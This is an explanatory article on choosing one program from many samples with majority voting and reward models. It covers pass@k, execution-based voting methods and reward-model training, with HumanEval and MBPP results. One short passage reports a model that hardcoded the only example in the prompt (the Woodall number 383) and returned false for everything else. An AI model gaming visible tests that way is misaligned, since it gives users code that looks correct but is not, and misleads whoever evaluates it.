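# Choosing one program from many with a reward model, and what it does to HumanEval scores

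## Sampling several programs and keeping one

Best-of-N selection is a way to get a better answer from a language model without changing the model. The system samples N programs for the same problem, called candidates, scores each with a second trained model, and returns the one with the highest score. The second model, called a reward model or verifier, takes the problem and one candidate as input and outputs a number meant to track whether the candidate is correct. The method suits code because a language model that fails on one attempt often succeeds on another.

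A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, a symbol or a fragment of either. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and software converts the scores into probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so the same question gives the same program each time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so repeated attempts can differ. The software divides the scores by a setting called the temperature before computing the probabilities. A low temperature favours the top few tokens, and a high one gives the rest a better chance.

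*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021), the paper that introduced OpenAI's code model Codex, shows eight programs that the 12-billion-parameter Codex wrote at temperature 0.8 for the same task, a function that reports whether a number is prime. Three are right and five are wrong. One of the wrong programs is an empty stub, and the other four look sound but return "true" for the number 1, because the loop that searches for divisors has nothing to run over. The three right programs handle small numbers outside the loop, a difference of a couple of tokens near the top of the function.

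Somebody who wants one working function needs the system to pick one of those three. Chen and colleagues had in mind a code-completion tool whose user types a prompt, supplies no tests, and does not want to read a hundred suggestions. A benchmark deliberately imposes the same restriction. A selector may read the problem and the candidates, and may run the candidates on inputs of its own, but it may not see the tests used for grading.

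Drawing more samples raises the chance that at least one program is correct. Chen and colleagues show three problems on which a single Codex sample succeeds with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. If the samples are independent, ten draws on the middle problem include at least one correct program about 84% of the time (1 − 0.83¹⁰), and a hundred draws on the hardest one do so about 39% of the time. Keeping one program then requires a way to identify a correct one among the samples.

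### The benchmarks

HumanEval, which Chen and colleagues released with Codex, consists of 164 handwritten Python problems. Each prompt contains a function signature and a docstring, a short description in plain English that often includes an example or two. The model writes the body, and the grader runs the finished function in a sandbox against an average of 7.7 tests per problem. The function counts as correct only if it passes every test. The tests are called "hidden" because the prompt leaves them out, but anyone can download them.

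A month later, Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) at Google introduced MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*. They paid crowdworkers to write 974 short tasks, each with a description of about one sentence, a reference solution and three tests. They then checked and edited a subset by hand, which left 426 cleaner problems. In their own experiments the prompt included all three tests, so none were hidden from the model. Very occasionally the model exploited this. When asked to recognise Woodall numbers, an integer sequence, it wrote a function that returns true for 383, the only positive example in the prompt, and false for everything else.

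Some wrong programs pass when there are only a handful of tests. Austin and colleagues wrote harsher tests for 50 of their problems and estimated that about 12% of the programs they had counted as solutions would fail them. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, built a testing framework called EvalPlus to address the same problem in HumanEval. They had ChatGPT propose around 30 difficult inputs per problem, automatically mutated those into roughly a thousand more, and compared each program's output with that of a reference solution. The resulting benchmark, HumanEval+, has an average of 764 tests per problem, about 80 times as many as the original. The original tests miss a bug in a ChatGPT function that should return the sorted common elements of two lists, but sorts them and then converts the list to a set, which loses the order.

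With greedy decoding, GPT-4 fell from 88.4% on HumanEval to 76.2% on HumanEval+, and two open models that had scored no higher than ChatGPT on HumanEval beat it on HumanEval+. Liu and colleagues also found defects in 18 of HumanEval's own reference solutions, including a date checker that rejects 31 December because of a missing pair of brackets. They rewrote all of the reference solutions. The project later extended MBPP in the same way. EvalPlus lists MBPP+ as having 35 times the original number of tests and, since a clean-up of broken tasks, 378 problems.

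The "plus" versions are better for comparing ways of choosing among programs, because the original HumanEval gives full marks to a selector that wrongly returns the set-converting function above.

Adding tests does not make the problems harder, though, and strong models already solve nearly all of them. *Semantic Voting* (Jiang, Yi and Zhu, 2026) reports greedy scores on HumanEval+ of 93.9% for a preview of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 95.7% for Gemini 3 Flash. At the first score, a selector could improve the result on only ten of the 164 problems, each worth 0.6 of a percentage point. Most of the informative experiments therefore use weaker models or harder problems.

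Two harder benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench, come up often. LiveCodeBench (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collects problems from programming contests and records their release dates, so that evaluators can use only those published after a model's training data ends. BigCodeBench has a completion version and an instruction version, each with a "Hard" subset. *ACECODER* (Zeng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small open coding model, scores 91.5% on HumanEval, 49.5% on the full completion version of BigCodeBench and 19.6% on that version's Hard subset.

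### pass@1 and pass@k

The usual score is pass@1, the share of problems for which the single returned program passes all the tests. Pass@k generalises this to the probability that at least one of k sampled programs passes.

The obvious way to measure pass@k is to draw k samples per problem and count the problems with a success, but the result jumps about from run to run. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number n of samples, count the c that are correct, and ask what would have happened on average if they had kept only k of the n:

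$$\text{pass@}k = \underset{\text{problems}}{\mathbb{E}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The denominator is the number of ways to pick k programs out of n. The numerator is the number of ways to pick k that are all wrong, so the fraction is the chance that none of the k programs is correct. If fewer than k of the samples are wrong, every pick includes a correct one and the bracket equals 1. Chen and colleagues used n = 200.

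If 3 of 10 samples for a problem are correct, the formula for k = 1 gives 1 − 7/10 = 0.30, the proportion of correct samples. For k = 5, there are 252 ways to pick five programs, and 21 of them include only wrong programs, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92.

Chen and colleagues' formula is unbiased. Suppose each sample is correct with probability p, independently of the rest. The fraction in the formula is the share of all possible picks of k programs that contain only wrong ones. Any one pick is all wrong with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the share also averages (1 − p)ᵏ, which is the probability that k fresh samples all fail. A shortcut is to use the 0.30 to compute 1 − (1 − 0.30)⁵, which gives 0.83, but Chen and colleagues show that the shortcut is too low on average. It treats the five picks as draws with replacement, as if the same wrong program could turn up twice.

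### Four scores for one model

"pass@1" on its own is ambiguous, since it does not say where the one program came from. Experiments on selection need four separate figures:

- The **greedy** score is pass@1 for the single program that greedy decoding produces.
- The **average** score is the share of individual samples that are correct, averaged over problems. It is what a selector would get, in expectation, by picking at random.
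- The **selected** score is pass@1 for the program that the selector under test returns.
- The **oracle** score, or pass@N, is the share of problems on which at least one of the N candidates is correct. No selector can beat it on the same candidates.

The estimator above covers two of these, the average when k = 1 and the oracle score when k = N = n.

The prime-number function is one of eight randomly picked HumanEval problems for which Chen and colleagues print eight Codex programs each. By their labels, 11 of the 64 programs are correct: three each for three problems, one each for two more, and none for the other three. The average score is 11/64, or 17%. The oracle score is 5/8, or 62.5%, because no selector can solve the three problems where all eight programs are wrong. A selector choosing from these programs could score anywhere from 0% to 62.5%.

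Zeng and colleagues report the same quantities for three open models on the whole of HumanEval, with 64 samples per problem at temperature 1.0:

| Model | Greedy | Average of 64 | Oracle of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-V0.3 | 36.6% | 37.1% | 87.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 68.9% | 61.7% | 93.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 91.5% | 86.0% | 98.2% |

The distance from average to oracle is the most a selector can gain over a random pick, and it shrinks from 50 points for the weakest model to 12 for the strongest. For Qwen, greedy decoding scores 5.5 points above the average, so a selector that beats a random pick by five points still returns worse programs than greedy decoding, which needs one sample where the selector needs 64. Comparing a selector only with the average can hide this. The gap between greedy and average can be larger. Liu and colleagues measured 73.2% with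 greedy decoding and 61.6% with sampling for the 34-billion-parameter WizardCoder-CodeLlama, even at the best of four sampling temperatures.

The best sampling temperature depends on how many programs are sampled. Chen and colleagues found that a mid-sized Codex did best at temperature 0.2 with one sample and at 0.8 with a hundred, because samples at a higher temperature are more varied and therefore more likely to include a correct program. Austin and colleagues saw the same pattern on MBPP. But the typical sample is worse at a higher temperature, so a selector often has to make up for that loss before it improves on a single low-temperature sample.

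Before anyone had trained a reward model to choose among programs, Chen and colleagues ranked Codex's samples by the probability that Codex itself had given them. Ranking by the average log-probability per token did better than picking at random. With Codex-S, a version trained further on correct functions, this method solved 44.5% of HumanEval problems from 100 samples each, compared with 37.7% for a single sample. An oracle that picked a correct sample whenever there was one would have solved 77.5%. Ranking by the sum of the log-probabilities, which penalises long programs, could do slightly worse than picking at random.

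Greedy pass@1 is still a normal way to report results when no one is choosing among several programs. For example, *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses it to score every condition on HumanEval+.

### Two rules for choosing

Write x for the problem, y₁ to y_N for the candidates and R for the reward model. Best-of-N selection returns

$$y^* = \underset{y_i \in \{y_1,\dots,y_N\}}{\arg\max}\; R(x, y_i),$$

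the candidate with the highest reward. The main alternative is majority voting, also known as self-consistency. It needs no reward model. Let aᵢ be the final answer that sample i reaches. The vote returns

$$a^* = \underset{a}{\arg\max} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a),$$

where the indicator 𝟙 is 1 if sample i gave the answer a and 0 if it did not. In other words, it returns the most common answer. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, writes the rule with an explicit extraction step, in which a parser pulls the answer out of each sample before the counting starts. For a sum that answer is a number. For a programming task it would be the program, and correct programs rarely match each other's text.

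Both rules were developed on school mathematics. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) sampled 100 solutions to each problem, used a fine-tuned GPT-3 to estimate the probability that each was correct, and returned the highest-ranked one. They estimated that this improved performance about as much as making the model 30 times larger. Earlier work on collaborative storytelling had also sampled and ranked outputs, but it used human preferences as the training signal, whereas Cobbe and colleagues used whether a solution reached the right final answer.

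The following year, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They reasoned that different correct lines of reasoning converge on one answer while mistakes tend to scatter, so the answer that most samples share is probably right. Choosing the most common answer from 40 samples per question raised the score of Google's PaLM from 56.5% to 74.4% on the same kind of grade-school problems, without extra training.

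Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier*, treat the vote as a special case of a verifier, one whose score for a solution is the number of samples that agree with it. A vote therefore needs some way to tell whether two candidates agree. A reward model scores each candidate separately and can score any text, but somebody has to train it first on examples of right and wrong programs.

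Papers use different terms for these ideas. *V-STaR* (2024) calls Cobbe and colleagues' verifier an outcome-supervised reward model and calls the selection rule "Best-of-k". Cobbe and colleagues write "test@N" for the oracle score. Jiang and colleagues use "Best-of-N" to mean taking the first candidate that is valid Python, without a reward model, so their "Best-of-N" figures are closer to an average score than to the score from reward-model selection.

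## When a majority vote works for programs and when it fails

DeepMind's AlphaCode chose contest submissions by a form of vote in 2022, and several groups have since used votes to pick a single program. Researchers still often say that majority voting does not work for code. In *Test-time Recursive Thinking*, Zhuang, Singh and colleagues (2026) had models attempt each problem over several rounds, carrying notes on failed attempts from one round to the next. They took a majority vote over the rounds for competition mathematics but used a different method for programming, because a programming problem has many valid implementations and "majority voting over answers is no longer applicable".

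A majority vote works on arithmetic problems because correct solutions end in the same number. The text of correct programs varies because the writer chooses the names, comments and method, but the programs can still behave the same way.

### Five texts, three behaviours

Take a function `largest(xs)` that should return the largest number in a list, or `None` if the list is empty. Suppose a model writes these five bodies for it:

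| | Body | `[3, 1, 2]` | `[-5, -2]` | `[]` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | `return max(xs, default=None)` | 3 | -2 | None |
| B | `s = sorted(xs); return s[-1] if s else None` | 3 | -2 | None |
| C | `ys = sorted(xs); return ys[-1] if ys else None` | 3 | -2 | None |
| D | `return max(xs)` | 3 | -2 | ValueError |
| E | `return max([0] + xs)` | 3 | 0 | 0 |

A, B and C are correct. D crashes on an empty list. E adds a zero to the list first, so it returns 0 when the list is empty or all its numbers are negative. No two programs have the same text, so each gets one vote. A system that breaks the tie at random returns a correct program 60% of the time, the same rate as picking at random without voting.

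If the selector compares outputs instead, A, B and C return the same three values, while D and E each return something different, so the correct behaviour wins by three votes to one. The selector doesn't need to know the right outputs, but it does need inputs on which the wrong programs behave differently from the correct ones. On `[3, 1, 2]` alone, all five programs return 3, and the vote is a random pick again.

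Agreement on a few inputs is only a stand-in for agreement on all of them. *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (2025) notes that deciding whether two programs are equivalent is coNP-hard in general, which means that nobody knows a fast method, and undecidable if the programs may run forever. The practical substitute is to test them. If two programs differ on a fraction δ of inputs, then m inputs drawn at random all miss the difference with probability

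$$(1-\delta)^m.$$

With 50 random inputs, a difference that affects 5% of inputs goes unnoticed about 8% of the time, and one that affects 1% goes unnoticed about 61% of the time. Some bugs show up on even fewer random inputs but are easy to find on purpose. A random list is almost never empty, for instance, but anyone testing `largest` would try the empty list.

### How much of the evidence to count

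The least drastic fix compares the programs without running them. A parser turns each program into a syntax tree, which records its structure, and software then renames the variables in a standard way and removes the docstring. B and C become identical and win with two votes. A still counts separately because it does the same job in a different way.

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes a system that sampled up to millions of programs per contest problem but could submit only ten. Thousands could remain after it discarded those that failed the examples in the problem statement. DeepMind trained a separate model to write new test inputs, ran the remaining programs on them and clustered programs that gave the same outputs. Inputs could help separate the programs even if they broke the problem's rules. Clustering was originally meant to avoid wasting submissions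 on programs that behave identically, but the developers found that it worked best to submit one program from each cluster, starting with the largest. They suggested that this was because correct programs tend to behave alike, while programs can be wrong in many ways.

In the same year Shi, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language to Code Translation with Execution*, introduced MBR-Exec for the case in which the system can return only one program. "MBR" stands for minimum Bayes risk, a rule long used in machine translation that picks the output with the least expected disagreement with the alternatives. If P is the set of candidates and T the set of test inputs, the rule is

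$$\hat{p} = \underset{p \in P}{\arg\min} \sum_{q \in P} \ell(p, q), \qquad \ell(p, q) = \max_{t \in T} \mathbb{1}[p(t) \neq q(t)].$$

The loss ℓ is 0 if two programs agree on every input and 1 if they differ on any. The winner therefore comes from the largest group of programs with identical outputs. A program that crashes counts as different from every other program, including others that crash. The model's own probabilities break ties.

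Shi and colleagues mostly used a single test input per problem, without its expected output. With 25 Codex samples, MBR-Exec reached 58.2% on MBPP. On Spider, a benchmark of database queries, it scored 63.6%, against 50.8% for greedy decoding. Some of the benefit of running programs comes from finding out which ones run. On Spider, discarding the queries that failed to run and taking the most probable one left scored higher than MBR-Exec.

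Requiring outputs to match on every input can separate equally good programs. Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Sample Step by Step*, measured how far samples agree to decide when to stop drawing more. They warned that comparing whole lists of outputs may overstate the disagreement, so they treated each input separately.

Launer, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Majority Voting for Code Generation*, count agreement one input at a time, a rule that they call functional majority voting. They first discard any candidate that crashes, times out or returns an invalid format on any input. Each remaining candidate cᵢ then gets the score

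$$S(c_i) = \sum_{j \neq i} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}(o_{i,k} = o_{j,k}),$$

where K is the number of inputs and $o_{i,k}$ is the output of candidate i on input k. The candidate with the highest score wins. In the table above, D drops out because of its crash, A, B and C score 7 each, and E scores 3.

A majority vote can pick different programs depending on whether it requires a match on every input or counts agreement input by input. Suppose there are five inputs and three correct programs, each of which gives an odd output on a different input that the problem rules out. Two other programs share a bug, agree with each other on all five inputs and never match the correct ones. If a match on every input is required, the buggy programs win by two votes to one. If agreement is counted input by input, each correct program scores 6 and each buggy one scores 5.

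*A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026) supports partial credit. It defines a family of similarity measures whose exponent sets how strict the comparison is, and shows that the strict rule is the limit as the exponent grows. It concludes that partial agreement is significantly more robust to noise. But when Shi and colleagues tried a per-input version of their loss on MBPP, which supplies three inputs per problem, they found no significant difference from the strict version. Using several inputs instead of one did help.

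Launer and colleagues tested their rule, functional majority voting, on LiveCodeBench, where most samples are wrong and a vote has more room to raise the score. With 64 samples per problem, Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged 30.8%, the vote scored 41.2%, and a perfect selector would have scored 48.9%. The vote thus closed a little over half the gap between a random pick and a perfect selector. With the "Thinking" version of the model, which averaged 37.7%, the vote did at least as well as GenCluster, which scored 52.7%. GenCluster also groups programs by behaviour, but then has a language model judge the groups in a tournament.

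For these results, Launer and colleagues ran the candidates on the benchmark's own test inputs, which a real user would not have, but did not use the expected outputs. Two programs that agree on all of those inputs must receive the same grade, so no cluster can mix passing and failing programs. The inputs are also valid, so it is fairly safe to discard every candidate that crashes, though this is not safe at all with inputs that a model has made up.

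### The Gemini experiments

Jiang and colleagues compared several of these rules in May 2026. They used preview versions of three Gemini models, 3.1 Pro, 3 Flash and 3.1 Flash Lite, each at a low, medium and high "thinking level", which controls how much the model reasons before it answers. They tested each combination on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, for a total of 18 configurations. The model wrote 50 candidate programs per problem at temperature 0.8. It also proposed ten kinds of input, such as "an empty list" or "a sorted list with duplicates", and wrote five concrete inputs of each kind, for a total of 50 inputs without expected outputs.

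The baseline was an exact-output vote, which discards every candidate that raises an error on any input and groups the rest by their full list of outputs. Jiang and colleagues compared it with three rules that make more use of the same runs:

- Weighted voting also groups candidates by output, but weights each one by the share of inputs on which it ran successfully.
- The rule that the paper calls MBR-Exec counts agreement input by input, unlike Shi and colleagues' default, and treats two programs that raise the same type of error as agreeing.
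- SemanticVote records a "fingerprint" for each program, which lists its output or type of error on every input. It groups identical fingerprints and returns the shortest program in the largest group, preferring groups with no errors.

| Model and thinking level | HumanEval+, exact-output vote | HumanEval+, other three votes | MBPP+, exact-output vote | MBPP+, other three votes | MBPP+, first valid program |
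|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 Pro, low | 75.0% | 97.6–98.8% | 77.2% | 96.8–97.4% | 96.8% |
| 3.1 Pro, medium | 77.4% | 96.3–98.2% | 75.4% | 95.5–95.8% | 95.8% |
| 3.1 Pro, high | 76.2% | 95.7–97.6% | 74.6% | 95.0–95.5% | 95.2% |
| 3 Flash, low | 64.6% | 95.1–96.3% | 59.5% | 95.0–95.2% | 95.5% |
| 3 Flash, medium | 65.9% | 95.1–96.3% | 51.3% | 91.8–92.3% | 92.6% |
| 3 Flash, high | 76.2% | 93.9–95.1% | 52.9% | 91.0–91.5% | 92.9% |
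| 3.1 Flash Lite, low | 51.8% | 92.1–92.7% | 39.4% | 90.7–91.5% | 91.0% |
| 3.1 Flash Lite, medium | 43.9% | 92.7–93.3% | 41.0% | 91.3–92.1% | 91.8% |
| 3.1 Flash Lite, high | 52.4% | 92.7–93.3% | 42.6% | 91.3–92.1% | 91.5% |

The last column is the paper's "Best-of-N" score, which involves no reward model. Jiang and colleagues measured it once per model on HumanEval+ and got 97.0% for Pro, 96.3% for Flash and 90.9% for Flash Lite.

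The exact-output vote did far worse than taking the first valid program, mainly because it discards any program that raises an error. Suppose the `largest` example had a fourth input, `None`, which the task does not allow. All five programs raise a TypeError on it, so the exact-output vote discards them all and has nothing to return. With fingerprints, each program gains one more entry, "TypeError", and A, B and C still form the largest group. The error rule hurt Flash Lite most, since its candidates more often hit at least one error.

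Jiang and colleagues report that the best of the other three rules beat the exact-output vote by 19 to 52 percentage points in every configuration, mostly because the exact-output vote did so badly. Compared with the first valid program, the best vote gained at most 0.6 points on MBPP+, and for Flash it scored lower at all three thinking levels. On HumanEval+ it gained up to 2.4 points for Flash Lite and 1.8 for Pro, and nothing for Flash. Comparing with greedy decoding can also overstate the gain from voting. On HumanEval+, Flash Lite scored 75.6% with greedy decoding and 93.3% with voting, but the first valid sample had already scored 90.9%.

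Voting had little room to improve the results, because on average the 50 candidates for a problem fell into only 1.2 to 1.5 groups, with 38 to 48 of them in the largest. A weak selection rule does little harm when nearly every candidate is correct, which also explains why voting on normalised syntax trees scored fairly well in the three HumanEval+ configurations where Jiang and colleagues tried it. It scored 95.7% for Pro, 94.5% for Flash and 90.9% for Flash Lite, far above the exact-output vote but no better than the first valid program in any of the three.

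None of the differences between SemanticVote and the other two rules that kept partial evidence was statistically significant. The source of the inputs mattered more. Jiang and colleagues fixed a pool of 100 candidates per problem and varied only that source. For Flash at medium thinking, the three rules scored 96.5 to 97.9% with the two-stage inputs described above, 94.4 to 95.8% with concrete inputs the model wrote directly, 88.7 to 89.4% with random inputs, and 85.9 to 86.6% with only the examples in the prompt. These figures cover the 142 problems for which all four sources produced inputs.

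SemanticVote works well with only a few good inputs. In a separate test with Flash at medium thinking, it scored 95.1% with five inputs, 96.3% with ten and 97.0% with thirty or more. Running 50 programs on 50 inputs took 10 to 30 seconds per problem, while the model itself took 90 to 700 seconds.

On HumanEval+, switching Flash from low to high thinking raised the exact-output vote's score by 12 points but lowered the other votes' scores by about one point. Jiang and colleagues attribute the drop to less varied candidates.

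Across the 18 configurations, SemanticVote still chose a wrong program 119 times when a correct one was in the pool. These selection errors involved only 52 different problems, 34 of which caused errors in more than one configuration. The largest group in these cases was smaller than usual, with about 26 of the 50 candidates. Greedy decoding solved the problem in 88 of the 119 cases, so a low-temperature sample can be right when the majority of high-temperature samples is wrong.

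### Voting without running the code

*ModeX* (Choi and Li, 2026) compares answers by text similarity instead of equality. It splits each answer into single words, word pairs and word triples. For each of these three sets, it divides the number of items two answers share by the number that appear in either, then adds the three results to get a similarity score. It then splits the answers into two groups where similarity is weakest and keeps the larger group. It repeats this until no clean division remains, and returns the answer most similar to the rest of the group. A variant, ModeX-Lite, does this comparison every 100 tokens and drops outliers while the model is still generating.

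Choi and Li tested both versions on the original HumanEval, with two 7-billion-parameter models:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | CodeLlama-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Single sample, average of 16 runs | 69.9% | 18.3% |
| LLM judge, 4 candidates | 70.1% | 12.8% |
| LLM judge, 16 candidates | 65.2% | 7.3% |
| Self-certainty, 16 candidates | 55.5% | 4.3% |
| Lowest perplexity, 16 candidates | 73.2% | 33.5% |
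| ModeX, 16 candidates | 75.6% | 32.3% |
| ModeX-Lite, 16 candidates | 78.7% | 29.9% |

The LLM judge is a language model that reads all the candidates and picks the one it considers best. It did worse with 16 candidates than with 4 on both models. Perplexity and self-certainty both use the generating model's probabilities. Choosing the program with the lowest perplexity is the same as choosing the one with the highest average log-probability, which the Codex developers tried in 2021.

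Text similarity gives some information about whether a program is correct, but the size of the gain is uncertain. ModeX beat the perplexity rule by four problems out of 164 with Qwen, but scored lower than the rule with CodeLlama. With only four candidates, ModeX on Qwen scored 67.1%, below the average for a single sample.

Some of the baselines also look strange. CodeLlama's 16 runs had a standard deviation of 15 points, several times what chance would produce on 164 problems. Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B averaged only about 30% for single samples, less than half the 7B model's score. Badly formatted answers that the grader could not run would explain both. If so, part of ModeX's gain may come from avoiding malformed answers, which a simple check for valid code could also do.

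ModeX gives no pass@1 for reward-model selection on code because, according to Choi and Li, no good reward model for code was available. Their results therefore cannot show whether a text vote does better or worse than a trained scorer on code. On MATH-500, where they did have a reward model, it scored 82.0% against the text vote's 78.0% with Qwen, and 63.0% against 49.3% with a Llama model.

A language model can also compare the candidates. In *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023) put all the candidates into one prompt and asked the model only to pick the one most consistent with the others. The judge in Choi and Li's experiments, by contrast, had to decide which program was best.

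With eight samples from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the method scored 45.5% on BIRD-SQL, a benchmark of database queries, compared with 45.6% for a vote on execution results and 42.4% for greedy decoding. On ARCADE, a set of data-science tasks in Python, it scored 30.1%, and the execution-based vote scored 29.8% or 30.3% depending on how strictly it compared results. Chen, Aksitov and colleagues did not test the method on HumanEval. It may not scale to large pools, since going from 8 to 16 samples lowered its accuracy on grade-school mathematics, perhaps because models are poor at counting and at handling long prompts.

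### What still defeats a vote on behaviour

A majority vote can pick a correct program even when most candidates are wrong, as long as the correct behaviour is more common than any single wrong one. If 30% of samples are correct and no bug appears in more than 10%, the vote will usually succeed. When one bug is more common than the correct behaviour, drawing more samples makes a wrong result more likely.

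Dai, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation*, describe a contest problem on which GPT-4o wrote a correct program about 7% of the time and made the same mistake about 23% of the time. Out of 50 samples, three or four would be correct and eleven or twelve would share the bug.

Across three models and two sets of contest problems, Dai and colleagues found that the largest group of programs that behaved the same way was wrong 52% of the time. In most of those cases, no selector could have helped, because the model had not produced a correct program. When at least one sample was correct, a wrong behaviour still outnumbered every correct one 12% of the time.

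Agreement is therefore weak evidence that a program is right. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation*, ran candidate programs for LiveCodeBench problems on inputs that the model had written. Among programs that matched the most common output on every input, 44.2% from Qwen3-4B and 51.9% from Qwen3-8B failed the hidden tests. Single samples from these models pass about 26% of the time, so full agreement roughly doubles the chance that a program is correct. Low agreement is much stronger evidence that a program is wrong. Of the programs that matched the most common output on half the inputs or fewer, more than 91% failed.

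A majority vote can also fail when a task has several valid outputs, because correct programs can disagree and the vote counts their outputs separately. In the contest problem on which GPT-4o struggled, a program must fill in the question marks in a string so that a second string appears inside it, in order but possibly with gaps. For the inputs "??" and "a", both "aa" and "ab" are correct. If 40% of the samples are correct but split evenly among four valid outputs, each output gets 10% of the vote and loses to a wrong output shared by 15%.

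Dai and colleagues get round this by having the model solve altered versions of the task as well. In one version it lists every valid output, and in another it works backwards from an output to the inputs that could have produced it. They keep the programs whose answers are consistent with each other. On 31 tasks with several valid outputs, this was significantly more reliable than choosing the largest group, but overall it used about five times as many tokens. Having the model write tests with expected outputs, as CodeT does, uses fewer tokens, but the same misunderstanding can end up in both the program and its tests.

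Voting on behaviour also requires running the code. Shi and colleagues could not easily run Bash commands in a sandbox, so they compared the commands' text using BLEU, a machine-translation metric that measures overlapping word sequences. Jiang and colleagues note that intentionally random programs produce different outputs each time they run. A large application that keeps data between requests also has no single output to compare.

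A majority vote is possible for the short functions in HumanEval and MBPP because they run quickly and return values that a computer can compare. When the code can't be run, voting is largely impossible, because only the text can be compared and correct programs rarely have matching text. A selector can then use text similarity, a language model's reading of the candidates, or a trained reward model.

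## Obtaining a reward model that can rank programs

There are four ways to score programs. The first is to use the generator's own probabilities, which it already computes when it writes the programs. The second is to prompt a language model to judge whether a program is correct. The third is to use a general-purpose reward model, which is trained mostly on preferences between chatbot answers but can score any text. The fourth is to use a reward model trained on programs with known test results. On one set of candidates, switching from one reward model to another changed the HumanEval score by more than 19 points.

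### From likelihoods to trained rankers

Ranking by the generator's own probability, as the Codex developers did in 2021, can favour a generic program over a correct one. Empty stubs are common under function headers, so a model may give a stub a high probability whatever the docstring asks for. Coder-Reviewer reranking corrects for this without any training. As Crupi, Tufano and Bavota explain in *Improving Code Generation via Small Language Model-as-a-judge* (2026), the method multiplies two probabilities:

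$$\text{score}(y) = p(y \mid x)\; p(x \mid y),$$

where x is the instruction and y the program. The Coder's probability, p(y | x), is the usual one. For the Reviewer's probability, p(x | y), a language model reads the program and software records how probable the original instruction is as a continuation. Suppose a stub has log-probabilities of −5 from the Coder and −40 from the Reviewer, and a real solution has −12 and −25. The stub wins on the Coder's number alone, but it loses on the sum, −45 to −37, because an empty function gives no hint of what the instruction was.

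Other groups trained a separate model on test results. CodeRL, published by Salesforce researchers in 2022, included a critic, a network that took a problem and a program and predicted whether the program would fail to compile, crash, fail a test or pass. The critic mainly provided feedback to the generator during reinforcement learning, but its predictions also helped decide which programs to refine or repair when the system was in use. CodeRanker, from the same year, was an early model trained only to rank finished programs. RankEF (2024) added a second training task, predicting the error message or the wrong output. All of these models can score a program without running it.

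Training a reward model to rank programs requires problems with tests, which are scarce. APPS, a common source of training problems, has only 5,000 training examples, most of them with a single test. The largest set that Zeng and colleagues knew of, TACO, has about 25,000, taken from contest websites that are already in most language models' training data. For their reward model, AceCodeRM, they had language models write the tests instead.

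### AceCoder's training pairs

The recipe turns existing coding questions into pairs of programs, one better than the other:

1. Zeng and colleagues pooled three public collections of Python questions and kept the 124,006 entries that contained a function or a class.
2. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each question in the style of LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, and imagined about 20 tests for it. The final dataset includes none of the original solutions.
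3. A stronger coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, wrote a program for each question. The researchers deleted every test that this program failed, and then every question with fewer than five tests left. That left 87,149 questions with an average of 16 tests each.
4. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, which would also become the reward model, wrote 16 programs per question. The researchers ran them all and recorded the share of tests that each one passed.
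5. They kept a pair of programs only if the better one passed more than 80% of the tests and led by more than 40 percentage points, and the worse one passed at least one test.

About 307,500 pairs remained, from 46,618 questions. The other questions had no pair that met the conditions, as happens when all 16 programs pass or all fail.

The filter in step 3 treats the stronger model's program as a reference solution. If that program is wrong, the filter deletes good tests and keeps wrong tests that match its mistake. But a wrong test survives only if two different models make the same error, and the remaining tests are at least consistent with one another.

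Suppose a question has 16 tests and five sampled programs pass 16, 14, 9, 3 and 0 of them. The pairing rule keeps only three of the ten possible pairs: 16 against 9, 16 against 3, and 14 against 3. Zeng and colleagues set the wide margin because a small difference in pass rate may not mean that one program is really better. They left out programs that pass no tests because the cause is often a small syntax error or a missing package.

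This is a drawback for selection. HumanEval gives no credit for a program that passes 14 of 16 tests, yet such a program can be the preferred one in a training pair. It is never paired with a program that passes all 16, because the worse program in a pair always fails more than 40% of its tests. The reward model is therefore not directly trained to distinguish a correct program from a near miss.

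### The Bradley-Terry loss

To build the reward model, Zeng and colleagues took Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct and added a layer that turns its internal state at the last token of the program into a single number, R(x, y). They then trained the whole network on the pairs with a loss based on the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 method for deriving a ranking from paired comparisons. If y⁺ is the better program and y⁻ the worse one, the loss for the pair is

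$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(R(x, y^{+}) - R(x, y^{-})\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The function σ converts the difference between the two scores into a probability that y⁺ is the better program. The loss is small when that probability is close to 1 and grows as it falls.

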